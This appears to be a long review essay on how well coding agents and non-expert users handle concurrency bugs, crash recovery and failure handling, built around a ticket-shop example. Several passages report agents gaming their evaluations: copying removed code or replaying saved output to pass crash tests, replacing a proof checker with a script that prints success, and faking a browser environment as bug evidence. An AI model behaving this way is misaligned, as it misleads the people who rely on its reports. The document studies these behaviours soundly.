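Coding agents seem to do much better when they are explicitly asked to make a program survive crashes and a test forces a crash. Some scientific simulations run for days, so they regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the data they need to resume after a failure. Deciding what to save and when normally takes an expert.

In *Towards Transparent Checkpointing with AI-driven Code Generation*, Nguyen, Bicer and colleagues (2026) removed the checkpoint code from six scientific programs and asked an agent running Claude Opus 4.7 to write it again. The agent succeeded on all six, taking 50 minutes on average. After a forced crash, the programs' finishing times were within 6 per cent of those with the original, human-written recovery code.

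The team's larger study, *LLM Agents as Resilience Engineers for Scientific Applications* (Nguyen, Bicer and colleagues, 2026), tested three models (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5) on 16 programs. The agent had a checkpoint library, instructions for using it and up to ten rounds of feedback. In each round, a separate test program killed part of the simulation midway, restarted it, and checked that the output was right and that the run was clearly faster than starting over.

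The agents produced working code in at least one of three attempts for 41 of the 48 combinations of program and model.

| Where the program keeps the data it needs to resume | Combinations that worked |
|---|---|
| In ordinary variables and arrays | 27 of 27 |
| Inside one framework | 11 of 12 |
| Spread over several modules | 3 of 9 |

An attempt took 73 minutes on average and cost between $54 with GPT-5.5 and $116 with Opus 4.7. The new code usually slowed normal runs by less than 3 per cent. Difficulty depended much more on where the data was than on the length of the program. When the data was spread over several modules, the agents struggled to work out which hidden values mattered, and a report of wrong output didn't identify the value they had missed. In some of the few successes, the agent stopped trying to choose and saved everything it could reach.

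These agents had more help than the models in *Safe by Accident*, since the researchers had named the problem and built a test for it. Recovery is also easier in one respect, because a simulation can safely repeat the work done since its last checkpoint, while a shop that repeats its last few minutes of work may charge people twice.

Nguyen and colleagues had to randomise the inputs and cut the agents off from the results of earlier runs because the agents tried to get around the test. At various points, the agents tried to copy the recovery code that the researchers had removed, to save the expected output and play it back, to ignore the checkpoint and recalculate everything, and to save only the part of the data that most affected the comparison.

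## Can agents and automatic checks find the faults that a user cannot see?

A shop owner who can't check code for a race condition can ask a second agent to review it, or tell the agent that wrote it to run automatic tests. If these checks were reliable, the owner would need no skill in checking code, and perhaps none in noticing possible faults. At present, agents can repair most faults that somebody describes to them, but they overlook most that nobody mentions. Automatic tools find timing faults that no trial purchase would reveal, provided somebody has specified what counts as a fault.

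### Bugs that nobody mentions

Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, searched the histories of 35 popular open-source projects for pairs of changes in which the second fixed a bug that the first had introduced. In the 212 pairs they chose, the bug had typically gone unfixed for about three months. They gave agents the task from the first change in each pair, with no hint of the bug, then ran one set of tests for the task and another for the bug.

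Across eleven models, agents completed 61 per cent of the tasks on average, but completed only 15 per cent while avoiding the later bug. Claude Opus 5 did best, with 25 per cent. Most of the bugs were easy to repair. One task changed the order of steps in a library, which made the library read the output of a Python generator twice. A program can read a generator's output only once, so the second read got nothing. Changing one line would have prevented this, but all eleven models missed it.

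When the researchers described the bug to five of the models and set the repair as a separate task, the models succeeded in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent when they had to anticipate the bug themselves. This slightly exaggerates the gap, because the 20 per cent figure also requires success on the original task. But the models still averaged only 28 per cent on the tests for the later bug alone. So the agents could usually make the repair but had not recognised that it was needed. They also did worse on bugs that produced a wrong result without an error message, as a double sale would.

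Asking for more care helped the stronger models. In one version, the prompt included an instruction to consider edge cases that the task didn't mention. In another, the agent reviewed its finished work with the review command built into Claude Code or Codex.

| Extra instruction | Opus 5: task done | Opus 5: later bug also avoided | GPT-5.6 Sol: task done | GPT-5.6 Sol: later bug also avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
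| None | 78% | 25% | 84% | 18% |
| Consider edge cases | 75% | 33% | 83% | 32% |
| Review the finished work | 68% | 36% | 70% | 24% |
| Both | 65% | 36% | 70% | 33% |

Self-review caught some of the bugs but also broke a lot of working code. Claude Sonnet 5 gained almost nothing from either instruction, and asking it to consider edge cases cut the share of tasks it completed from 60 to 45 per cent. An owner who asks an agent to check its work may therefore get a program with fewer hidden faults but more visible ones.

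None of this shows that people would do better. In all 212 cases, a programmer had written the bug and reviewers had missed it, so the original programmers would score zero. The test leaves out the bugs that programmers foresaw. It also covers bugs of every kind, not just those in concurrency and failure handling, and the models tested are a generation behind GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5.

### From a complaint to its cause

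Suppose two people have already turned up for one seat, and the owner reports it to an agent. *DISTDEBUG-BENCH* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents can trace a complaint to the code responsible. It used 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems, which are programs that run on several machines at once. For each bug, the agent got the incident report, any accompanying logs, and the code from before the repair. It had to identify the faulty blocks of code, often only a few lines long, but didn't have to fix them.

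GPT-6 Astra did best of the thirteen models, finding 73 per cent of the faulty blocks, one percentage point more than Claude Opus 5.5. Fewer than half of the blocks it flagged were faulty, so someone would still have to sort the real causes from the rest. Its answers also varied noticeably between attempts on 14 of the 120 bugs.

When there was no crash trace, GPT-6 Astra found 95 per cent of the blocks if the bug report named the faulty function, but 66 per cent if it gave no such pointer. A report such as "Two people have the same seat" does not name a function.

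Jiang and colleagues call the agents' main weakness tunnel vision, meaning that they settle on an early explanation and rarely look elsewhere. One report about ZooKeeper, a service that keeps groups of servers coordinated, focused on how the servers reach agreement. Agents often searched only the folder that handled agreement, but the fault was in a file in the folder above.

The figures are weaker evidence of tunnel vision than the example. The agent's final answer lay outside the first two source files it had opened in only 26 of 124 runs. But 103 of the 124 runs came from a setup that the researchers had used only with two older models, GPT-5.2-Codex and o4-mini. Answers in the first two files were also often right. Of those 98 runs, 71 succeeded, compared with 9 of the other 26, perhaps because the bugs in those 26 were harder. Still, in 27 of the 44 failed runs, the agent's answer was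 in one of the first two files.

*DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) required a repair as well, and used a hidden test to check whether it worked. It contains 60 bugs from 13 distributed systems. Ten models, now several versions old, repaired an average of 31 per cent of the 31 hardest bugs from a description of the symptom. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, repaired 52 per cent.

The researchers then repeated the test with short debugging notes, such as a log, a crash trace or remarks on suspicious parts of the code. The average rose to 50 per cent, and GPT 5.4 reached 68. For the four timing bugs in the group, the average rose from 30 to 75 per cent. An engineer would know to collect such evidence, but a shop owner probably wouldn't. Collecting it may not need an engineer, though, because an agent wrote the notes in this test. The agent wrote them for bugs that other people had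 already found and fixed, which is easier than starting from a complaint.

Accurate notes could also mislead an agent. In one case the notes showed that disk use had grown past 512 megabytes, but the real fault was a stuck thread that should have been copying data to another server. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that 512 megabytes was also the default limit for one of the system's logs, and spent 45 of its 205 steps reading storage code unrelated to the fault. Over all the paired runs, the notes turned 72 failures into successes and 13 successes into failures.

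A tool can gather some of this evidence without anyone's help. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *An End-to-End Approach for Fixing Concurrency Bugs via SHB-Based Context Extractor*, built a system called ConFixAgent that works in a loop:

1. Java Pathfinder, the model checker from the CONCUR benchmark, looks for an interleaving that makes the program fail.
2. A second program works out which parts of the code could run at the same time and affect the same data, and discards the rest.
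3. A language model reads the failure report and the remaining code, and writes a repair.
4. The checker runs again. The loop ends when it finds nothing more or reaches a limit.

ConFixAgent repaired 33 of 43 concurrency bugs in Java programs. It used GPT-4, now a very old model, which suggests that a good checker can contribute a lot. A general coding agent with the same model and the same failure reports repaired 40 per cent on average, against 76 per cent for ConFixAgent. Discarding irrelevant code seems to account for 14 of those 36 points, because ConFixAgent repaired 62 per cent without that step.

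The system did worse on deadlocks. It repaired all three in which threads competed for locks, but only one of the seven in which a thread waited for a signal that never came. One failed repair of another kind changed the number of threads the program used, which altered what the program did. The researchers had also left out bugs that Java Pathfinder couldn't detect, so the score covers only faults that a checker can already recognise.

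### An agent that chooses the order

Java Pathfinder explores thread interleavings systematically, which becomes impractical in a large program. Controlled scheduling, the method behind Fray, tries only a selection of them. Fray adds a stopping point before each operation on shared data, and a thread that reaches one waits until the scheduler lets it continue. A single run may contain thousands of these scheduling decisions, of which only a handful matter for any given bug. Older tools make them at random or by general rules, neither of which takes account of the program's purpose.

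*REINS* has an agent pick out the decisions that matter. Applied to the ticket shop, it would go roughly like this:

1. The tool runs the program normally and records which purchases touch which data, and what locks they hold. Both purchases read and write the stock, and neither holds a lock.
2. The agent reads the code and forms a suspicion, which is that Anna's and Ben's purchases could both read "1" before either writes.
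3. It writes a short plan: with the stock at one, Anna reads, then Ben reads, then Anna writes.
4. The scheduler holds Anna's purchase just before its write until Ben's has read the stock. It makes all other decisions at random.
5. The agent examines the result. If the planned order never occurred, or occurred without harm, the agent revises the plan or drops the suspicion.

A mistaken suspicion costs time but doesn't produce a false alarm, because the tool counts a bug only when a run actually fails.

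The researchers tested REINS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on five versions of each of 15 programs, with 20 concurrency bugs planted in each version. With five hours per version, REINS triggered 769 of the 1,500 bugs, compared with 731 for the best older tool and 439 for random scheduling. Its lead over the best older tool was modest, and it did worse than that tool on several programs, mainly where a bug appeared only if a variable reached an unusual value. The procedure itself did help the agent. On the five versions of one video program, REINS found 68 of 100 bugs, while an agent with the same scheduler but no set procedure found 46.

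REINS also found six previously unreported bugs in two Mozilla projects. Three were in Firefox's JavaScript engine, and the developers have fixed them. One of the other three is a deadlock in which two threads take the same two locks in opposite orders, as Anna and Ben did with the ticket and the parking space.

An agent with the right tools can find races that experienced programmers have missed. It can still miss about half of the races planted in the code after hours of testing, although some of those needed input data that none of the tools received.

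Another limit of REINS is that it doesn't look for runs that finish normally with a wrong result. It recognises a bug when the program crashes, stops responding or violates a check written into its code. If the shop sells one seat twice and keeps running, REINS won't report the double sale unless somebody has added a check on the number of tickets sold.

### Tests that need a rule

Property tests provide such a check by trying to break a stated rule. For the ticket shop, the test program would generate hundreds of sequences of purchases, cancellations and refunds, run each one, and look for any that oversell the seats. When it finds one, it usually reduces it to the shortest version that still fails, which makes the cause easier to see. It has to run purchases at the same time to catch Anna and Ben's collision, and it works best when something also controls their order.

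Agents are now good at writing these tests when they can find the rules in a document. In *PBT-Bench* (2026), agents read the documentation of 40 Python libraries, worked out rules from it and wrote tests for them. The best agent caught 83 per cent of the planted bugs. Different models missed different bugs, and all the combinations of model and prompt together reliably caught 99.5 per cent. Paying for several models may therefore be worthwhile, as paddo's experience with a second company's reviewer suggests.

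Agents also find real bugs. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), an agent running Claude Opus 5 tested established software, and the researchers reported 180 bugs to the developers, who have confirmed 65 as new. Only 24 of the 180 were crashes, unhandled errors or programs that hung, so detecting most of the bugs required knowing the correct result. Databases were the hardest target, with 5 new confirmed bugs from 240 places tested.

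Luu strongly supports random testing. He spent the first decade of his career at Centaur, a processor company that tested its designs this way around the clock and did no code review by default. Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. He finds that a fuzzer written by an agent exposes real and often serious bugs in most projects within minutes.

But he also finds that these fuzzers miss "all kinds of basic things" that a person would cover even in a hurry. As of June 2026, he could get good coverage by telling the agent how to vary and combine the inputs, which "heavily relies on the user to provide direction". When he looked into why some people praise the tests that agents write by default, he found that the praise came from people who, like the shop owner, had done almost no testing before. People who care about testing mostly rate the same kind of test between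 marginally useful and worthless.

When Luu tests software in a field he doesn't know, he expects his tests to have gaps. He hasn't managed to build a loop of agents that fills those gaps without outside feedback, such as occasional human input, logs or customer complaints. In a small shop, complaints can come late because two buyers' orders may not conflict for years.

Luu gives an example of why evidence from an agent needs checking too. In mid-2025 he asked Codex to show that a particular change had caused a bug. It produced a convincing video of a feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu tried both versions by hand and found that the agent had built an artificial browser environment to create the effect. That was an old model, and he now has several independent agents check each reported bug, which he says cuts false reports substantially. A shop owner could check a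 broken button by hand, as Luu did, but couldn't check a race condition that way.

Fault injection is the standard way to test how a program behaves when something outside it breaks. The tester deliberately loses, delays or duplicates a message, or stops a program partway through its work, and checks the result. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. The timing of a fault matters as much as the fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites Legolas, a 2024 tool that uses the program's state to decide when to inject a fault. Legolas found 20 previously unknown bugs in six mature distributed systems. Agents can also make good use of such tests, and those in Nguyen and colleagues' study used one to add crash recovery, but the researchers had chosen the fault and written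 the test.

Deterministic simulation goes further and replaces everything unpredictable around the program. A simulated clock replaces the real one, a simulated network controls which messages arrive, and a fixed starting number determines every choice that would otherwise be random. The same number always produces the same run, so a failure that would appear once in a million purchases becomes repeatable. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) describes tests of this kind for the software that surrounds an agent. A fake clock lets minutes of retries pass in milliseconds, and a scripted substitute for the AI service fails on demand. Before making the intended code changes, the tester makes three identical runs and introduces trial changes to confirm that the tests detect them.

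Coding agents could presumably build such simulators, though there seem to be no published measurements of how well they do it. A simulator would suit the ticket shop, whose owner can't ask a real card company to lose replies. But the simulated card service can fail only in the ways its author thought of. If it never carries out a charge after the shop has stopped waiting, even a million simulated purchases won't show how the shop handles a late charge.

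### Proving that a fault cannot happen

A proof can cover every interleaving, including those that tests miss. Suppose the shop has one seat and now lowers the stock in a single step: "if the stock is at least one, lower it by one and record a sale". The rule is that the shop never sells more than one seat. A proof usually shows that the rule holds at the start and that no step can break it.

The second part fails at first. If one ticket were already sold and the stock still stood at one, the next purchase would bring the number sold to two. This can't happen in the shop, but nothing in the rule excludes it. The proof therefore needs a stronger statement, called an inductive invariant:

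> stock + sold = 1, and stock is never below zero.

At the start, the stock is one and the number sold is zero, so they add up to one. Each sale lowers the stock by one and raises the number sold by one, so the sum stays at one. A sale happens only when the stock is at least one, so the stock can't fall below zero and the number sold can't exceed one. The argument works for any number of buyers, in any order.

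Finding the stronger statement is often the hard part, and agents can now do it for some real systems. *TLAPS-Bench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents descriptions of such systems in TLA+, a formal language for concurrent and distributed programs, and the properties to prove. GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31 of 70. The agents could test their guesses with model checkers, but only a complete proof that passed a proof checker counted.

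One property came from etcd, a system in which a group of servers elects a leader. The property is that two servers can never both lead in the same term. An agent proved it from two stronger facts, that every leader has votes from a majority and that no server votes for two candidates in one term. Any two majorities share at least one voter, so two leaders in the same term would have to be the same server. Cheng and colleagues also had agents prove properties of several database logs that engineers had tested heavily but never proved.

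Some agents tried to pass the test without a valid proof. One added an assumption that was false by definition, from which any conclusion follows. Another relied on a supporting claim without proving it. A third replaced the proof checker with a short script that printed a success message. The test setup blocked these attempts by fixing the property and the description in advance, tracking every supporting claim, and checking the final proof on a clean machine. The owner of a ticket shop would need a person or product to apply the same safeguards to an agent that writes both the rule and the proof.

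A proof about a description also doesn't cover a program that departs from the description. *TLA-Verus* (2026) narrows this gap by translating TLA+ properties into Verus, a tool that checks proofs about program code, and having agents write the proofs there. *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (2026) mentions Specula, a tool that instead derives the description from the code, and notes that writing a correct specification takes specialised expertise. A faithful description of the original ticket shop would include its race, and a model checker could then find the double sale, but only if someone had specified that a seat must not be sold twice.

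### "No ticket is sold twice"

Proof-writing will probably keep improving, but even a complete and valid proof covers only the property that was proved. Suppose an agent has proved that no seat in the shop ever has two buyers. Anna buys seat 14. The shop marks the seat as hers and sends the charge to the card service, which takes $50, but the reply gets lost. The shop sends the charge again without an idempotency key, and the service takes another $50. Anna has paid twice, yet the proof is correct because seat 14 has had only one buyer.

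The obvious response is to add a rule about charges. Each new rule in this table applies together with the ones above it.

| Rule added | What the shop may still do |
|---|---|
| No seat has two buyers | Charge Anna twice for her seat |
| No purchase leads to two charges | Charge Anna once and never send the ticket |
| Everyone who pays eventually gets a ticket or a refund | Give Ben a ticket without charging him |
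| Nobody gets a ticket without paying | Sell nothing at all |

The last line is Lampson's program that does nothing. To exclude it, someone has to state what the shop must do, for instance that a buyer with a working card who asks for an available seat eventually gets one. The third rule also requires something to happen. Engineers call such requirements liveness properties, and they call rules that forbid something safety properties.

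Every rule also depends on assumptions about the outside world. If the formal description assumes that the card service always answers, the shop never has a reason to retry. An agent can then prove that no purchase leads to two charges, even for a shop without idempotency keys. The proof is valid but useless for a real shop, because real card services sometimes fail to answer. Someone who reads only the rule won't notice the problem.

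A model checker could help in another way if the description it checks were more realistic and allowed late commits. Li proved that without keys or a limit on delays, checking alone can't guarantee both that a charge happens and that it never happens twice. If someone asks for both guarantees, the model checker can produce a sequence of events in which the shop breaks one of them. The sequence shows that someone has to make a choice, and an agent could take that choice to the owner. The tool would then have helped reveal the problem, but only because its user had included late commits.

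### Who supplies the rule?

Some rules don't have to come from the owner. An agent can be expected to know, for example, that hardly any shop wants to charge a customer twice. Agents can also take rules from documents. *LogicHunter* (2026) tests three popular frameworks for building agents. The main difficulty is knowing what the right output would be, so an agent reads the documentation, inspects the running program and tries out small pieces of code before it judges a result. This method found 40 new bugs, 30 of which the developers have confirmed, and 91 per cent of the bugs the agent reported were real.

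A new ticket shop has no such documentation. The agent has to ask the owner whether the shop may oversell by two per cent to allow for people who never turn up, and how long it should hold a seat while someone looks for their card, because only the owner can decide these things.

Agents are fairly good at getting requirements out of a client who has them. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from real freelance jobs on Upwork that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent started with an incomplete request and could question a simulated client before writing any code. It then had to finish the job without further help. The researchers tested both the finished software and the agent's understanding of what the client wanted.

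| Model | Understanding of the requirements | Software that passed every test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88% | 67% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 84% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 63% |

Of the nine models, those that scored higher on understanding the requirements also tended to produce more working software. The right-hand column is a strict measure because a model failed the whole task if it failed a single test.

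However, the simulated client was unusually helpful. It had the complete requirements, and a second AI model corrected its answers before the agent saw them. The agents also had instructions to ask about important details. Real clients seem slower to give their requirements. In the Upwork conversations where requirements came up after the initial request, an average of 69 per cent of those requirements appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. The rest came later, when an agent that asks questions only at the start would already have started work.

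The shop owner may not have an answer. *ClarEval* (2026) simulates a user without technical knowledge. When the agent asks about something that the user's instructions don't cover, the user replies, "I don't have specific requirements for that; please follow standard best practices." That reply is good enough for double charges, because the best practice is to use a key. It doesn't settle what to do about overselling, since an airline and a small theatre may have good reasons to follow different practices.

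Agents also have to pick the right questions, because an owner who gets fifty of them will stop reading. The existing method ClarifyGPT has a model write several programs for the same request and asks about the points where they behave differently. *CONTRA* (2026) argues that this leads to many unnecessary questions, since two programs may differ only because one contains a mistake. Its own method tries to keep the questions whose answers would change what the program does. In tests with four agents, it balanced asking necessary questions and avoiding unnecessary ones better than the other methods did.

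Comparing sample programs would help little in Anna and Ben's case if every sample contained the same race, or if the comparison ran only one purchase at a time. The agent first has to identify the possible collision, and the results of Patel and colleagues suggest that agents are weakest at this step. Their instruction to consider edge cases helped the stronger models, so the maker of a coding agent could add a similar instruction to every task and list simultaneous buyers, lost replies and repeated messages as known trouble spots.

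The questions can be simple. For example, an agent could ask, "If the card company doesn't answer, should the shop hold Anna's seat until it finds out whether she has paid, or offer the seat to Ben and refund Anna if the charge turns up later?" The owner can answer without knowing what a timeout is. Nobody seems to have tested whether agents ask real shop owners questions like this, or whether the answers lead to programs that behave as the owners intended.

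## Do people who know less get worse results from coding agents?

People who know less do get worse results, by the available measures. Most of the gap is between people who know almost nothing about a task and people who know it moderately well. Having a job in software makes much less difference. But these measures count a program as a success if it seems to work, as the ticket shop does even when it can sell the same seat twice.

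The largest study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026.

### How Anthropic rated the sessions

Anthropic used a model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, instead of researchers to read the transcripts and judge how expert each user was, what job they probably had and whether they got what they wanted.

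The model rated expertise on five levels, from novice to expert, based on how precisely people gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or the reverse. The rating applied only to the task at hand, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and spot the month-end case it gets wrong.

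The model inferred occupations from clues such as file names, vocabulary and the documents people mentioned. It was instructed not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts still counts as a lawyer. It could infer an occupation in about 70 per cent of sessions.

Anthropic measured success by having the model classify sessions by whether people had done what they set out to do. A verified success also needed at least one piece of concrete evidence, such as passing tests, a commit (a saved change to the project's code) that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation. Anthropic excluded the roughly 8 per cent of sessions with no clear goal.

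| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and up) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and up) |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and up) |
| Gave up after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

"Trouble" means clear evidence that something went wrong, such as an error, a failed test or a frustrated user. "Gave up" means the session failed without producing any code. All these figures compare sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month and subject, and separate people in software jobs from the rest.

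More than three-quarters of the novices' sessions at least partly succeeded. The 15 per cent in the first row includes only sessions with hard evidence of success, which many sessions don't leave.

Occupation mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for everyone else. For at least partial success, the figures were 89 and 88 per cent. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of the software group, and managers slightly outperformed it. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing an agent, or may be more likely to say so when they get what they asked for. People in software jobs and everyone else both improved over the seven months, but the five-point gap between them stayed the same.

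Experts also got more work out of each instruction. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, such as reading a file or running a command, while one from an expert led to about 12. Much of that difference comes from the kinds of work experts do and the models they use. After adjusting for such factors, Anthropic found that each step up in expertise went with 9 per cent more actions. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41 per cent more (1.09⁴ ≈ 1.41), compared with 140 per cent in the raw figures.

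### A faulty shop can be a verified success

Suppose the owner asks for a ticket shop. The agent writes it, runs some tests and commits the code, and the owner buys a ticket and types "great, it works". This session has every hard sign of success that Anthropic looked for. The shop may still sell the last seat twice, charge Anna again after a lost reply or issue a refund for each copy of a repeated message, because these faults can all stay hidden during the session.

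Anthropic acknowledges that it couldn't track the code after the session ended, so it doesn't know whether anyone used the code. The gap between novices and experts could therefore be wider in working shops than in verified successes if experts prevent faults that novices never see, or narrower if both get the same hidden faults from the same model.

Some of the measured gap may come from the method. The model's rating of a user's expertise depended partly on what they asked Claude to verify, and its rating of a session's success depended partly on whether tests had passed. Users who ask for tests are therefore likely to score higher on both, whether or not the tests improve the program. The model also based both ratings on the same transcript, so a user may look more competent just because the session went smoothly.

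Novices may also leave less evidence of success. A good program doesn't count as verified without a commit, a test or thanks from the user, and a shop owner who has never heard of a commit won't ask for one. This can't explain the whole gap, because novices also did worse on partial success, which doesn't require that kind of evidence.

Anthropic compared some of the model's ratings with other data. More than 90 per cent of the sessions that the model classed as creating or changing code also showed code changes in Claude Code's automatic records. There is no automatic record of expertise to compare the model's ratings with. Anthropic sells Claude Code, so it has a commercial interest in the finding that people outside software do nearly as well. But it also reported figures for novices that are less flattering to the product, which is some reason to think that it didn't select only the favourable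 results.

### Who decides what happens when a charge fails?

Anthropic also had the model list the important decisions in each session and attribute each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. Execution decisions covered which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, users made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

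Many choices about handling failures look like technical details but have business consequences. The agent may end up making these choices when the person decides what to build and the agent works out how, even though that division of labour sounds sensible. For example, if the agent writes code that retries a failed card charge three times, that code can determine whether a customer pays twice. An engineer who reads it can turn the retry back into a planning decision by asking whether the card service accepts idempotency keys, but the business owner probably never sees the code.

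The list is also limited to decisions that somebody made. If neither the owner nor the agent thinks of two people buying at once, the transcript contains no decision about it, even though the shop will still behave in some particular way when Anna and Ben click at the same time.

### Whose domain is a message queue?

Anthropic concludes that coding agents are making a coding background less relevant, and that success depends more on knowing a domain well. For the ticket shop, that could mean two different things.

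Perhaps the relevant domain is selling tickets. The owner knows how many people don't turn up, what touts do and how long buyers need to find their card. In that case, the owner already has the expertise that matters, and an engineer adds little.

But Anthropic defined expertise by task, and the ticket shop involves many tasks. When the owner asks an agent why a refund went out twice, the question is about a message queue, so the relevant domain is distributed systems. Someone with twenty years in ticketing is a novice at that task, just as the senior engineer is a beginner at Rust. If domain expertise matters, then an engineer's knowledge would still matter, at least for questions like this one.

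Anthropic's figures fit either reading, because it doesn't report separate results for work on concurrency or failure handling. The accountant in its example can do without Python because they know what the accounts should show and would notice a wrong total. The shop owner can also spot a wrong ticket price or a missing booking fee. But after a double sale, the stock record shows zero, as it should, so it doesn't reveal the error. Knowing the business is probably enough to catch faults that appear in the results people look at, but much less useful for catching other faults.

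We can't tell from the small gap between occupations whether coding agents make judgement about concurrency unnecessary. Suppose one coding session in fifty raises a question about timing, and people in software jobs always get it right while everyone else always gets it wrong. A perfect measure of success would then show a gap of only two percentage points. Anthropic's measure might show no gap, because code with a race condition can still pass its tests.

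### Knowing that something may be wrong

Many people without training realise that a working program may be faulty, according to *From Prompting to Verification*, a survey by Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026). Early this year, they questioned 162 people who vibe-code, 54 in each of three groups: people with no programming training, learners who had done tutorials, courses or small projects, and professionals. Participants rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives each group's median answer.

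| Statement, in short | No training | Learners | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI code looks right but hides deeper problems | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| I usually run the code once to see if it works | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| I get the AI to find or fix its own mistakes | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After an error, I prompt again instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |

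The groups didn't differ reliably on the first three statements. On the last two, people without training agreed more than professionals did. About 45 per cent of the professionals said they always check AI-generated code before using it, and only the untrained group included people who never do.

Fawzy and colleagues call this a gap between perception and action. But the awareness is very general. An owner can agree that AI code hides problems without being able to name one, and a vague worry doesn't prompt them to ask what happens when two people try to buy the last ticket at the same time. The survey had no questions about timing faults, so we can't tell from it whether the three groups are equally good at noticing them.

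Prompting again may also be a reasonable response to an error. In the crash tests by Mahmud and colleagues, good models repaired nearly all of the unsafe programs once somebody told them that a crash could do damage. But a race produces no error message to paste back into the prompt, so the owner's difficulty is noticing the problem in the first place.

The differences between the groups are also modest. Group membership accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers about prompting again and 7 per cent for giving up. Once Fawzy and colleagues adjusted for how long people had used these tools and how many hours they spent vibe-coding and coding without AI, group membership no longer reliably predicted the answers. People who coded more without AI checked the AI's code more often and relied less on prompting again, so practice may matter more than a job title. But a survey of 162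 people can't separate the two very well, since professionals have most of the practice. After the adjustments, the estimated odds of more frequent checking were still 40 per cent higher for professionals than for people without training, with a margin of error from 17 per cent lower to more than double.

All of this is self-reported. Most participants used ChatGPT, and only 6 per cent of the untrained group used Claude, so many were probably not working with an agent like those in Anthropic's study.

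*Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), an earlier review by the same researchers, gives a worse impression of how people check code. It covers 518 accounts of vibe coding from blogs, forums and news articles, 132 of which described how people checked the code. In 36 per cent of those, people skipped testing and review. In 18 per cent they simply trusted the code, in 10 per cent they left the checking to the AI, and in 29 per cent they tested or edited the code by hand.

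These are shares of published accounts, and one article could supply several of them. Fawzy and colleagues also left out experienced developers who checked their code carefully, because they didn't count that as vibe coding. The review shows that people do use unchecked code, but not how common this is or whether training reduces it.

### What professionals do differently

Professional developers watched coding agents closely in the autumn of 2025. For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) observed 13 developers at work for 45 minutes each and surveyed another 99. All had at least three years' experience.

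Nine of the 13 developers worked on tasks within their expertise and let an agent write the code, and all nine carefully reviewed every change. They also gave the agents only a little work at a time. Two developers had plans with more than 70 steps but never let an agent carry out more than six at once.

Three others were working outside their usual field and behaved more like the shop owner. They stated what they wanted, let the agent take the lead and didn't necessarily review its code. Anthropic's decision to rate expertise by task therefore makes sense, because professionals may also stop reading the code when the task is unfamiliar.

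They still had skills that the owner lacks. One asked the agent for a plan and used general engineering experience to judge whether each step could be tested. Two refused to let the agent install certain packages, and another used a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs, to fix faulty code. An engineer who has never built a ticket shop would probably do some of the same things when building one.

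In the survey, 65 of the 99 respondents said their own expertise was critical to using agents well. Nobody thought agents could work entirely on their own, and 12 said agents couldn't replace human expertise or decisions. Respondents thought agents were good at small, simple tasks (33 comments in favor of using them and 1 against) and poor at complex ones (3 in favor and 16 against). Huang and colleagues recruited the respondents through AI projects on GitHub, so most of them liked the tools.

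But this evidence only covers what professionals did and believed. Huang and colleagues didn't compare the professionals' finished programs with those of people who supervised less, so we can't tell whether the supervision worked. The models have also improved a great deal since then, and the Claude Code team now tries to minimize the time people spend on review.

*Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (Cynthia, Das and Roy, 2026), a study of public code, is slightly more relevant to timing faults. It examined 9,427 pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) that agents wrote up to August 2025. It compared each project's core developers, the 20% who contributed most, with its peripheral ones.

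Peripheral developers accepted 19 per cent of the agents' changes without running any automatic checks, compared with 11 per cent for core developers. Peripheral developers also wrote fewer review comments, and none of their comments in the sample that Cynthia and colleagues classified were about timing.

That is weak support for the idea that less experienced people don't think to ask about races. "Peripheral" means only that someone has contributed little to that project, so a concurrency expert who is new to it would also count. The overall mix of topics in the two groups' comments didn't differ reliably, and nobody knows how many of the changes contained a timing fault for a reviewer to find.

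### Two programs that people built for work

Reports of non-programmers building software for their jobs seem to be direct evidence that people can do without this knowledge, but the strength of that evidence depends on who the builders were.

*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how Cristina Mancas, a primary school teacher in Bucharest with no background in software development, made a program to manage school trips, with records of classes, pupils, destinations and payments. She wrote a detailed description of it, mostly in Romanian, and gave it to Google's AI Studio, which built a working web application in about seven minutes.

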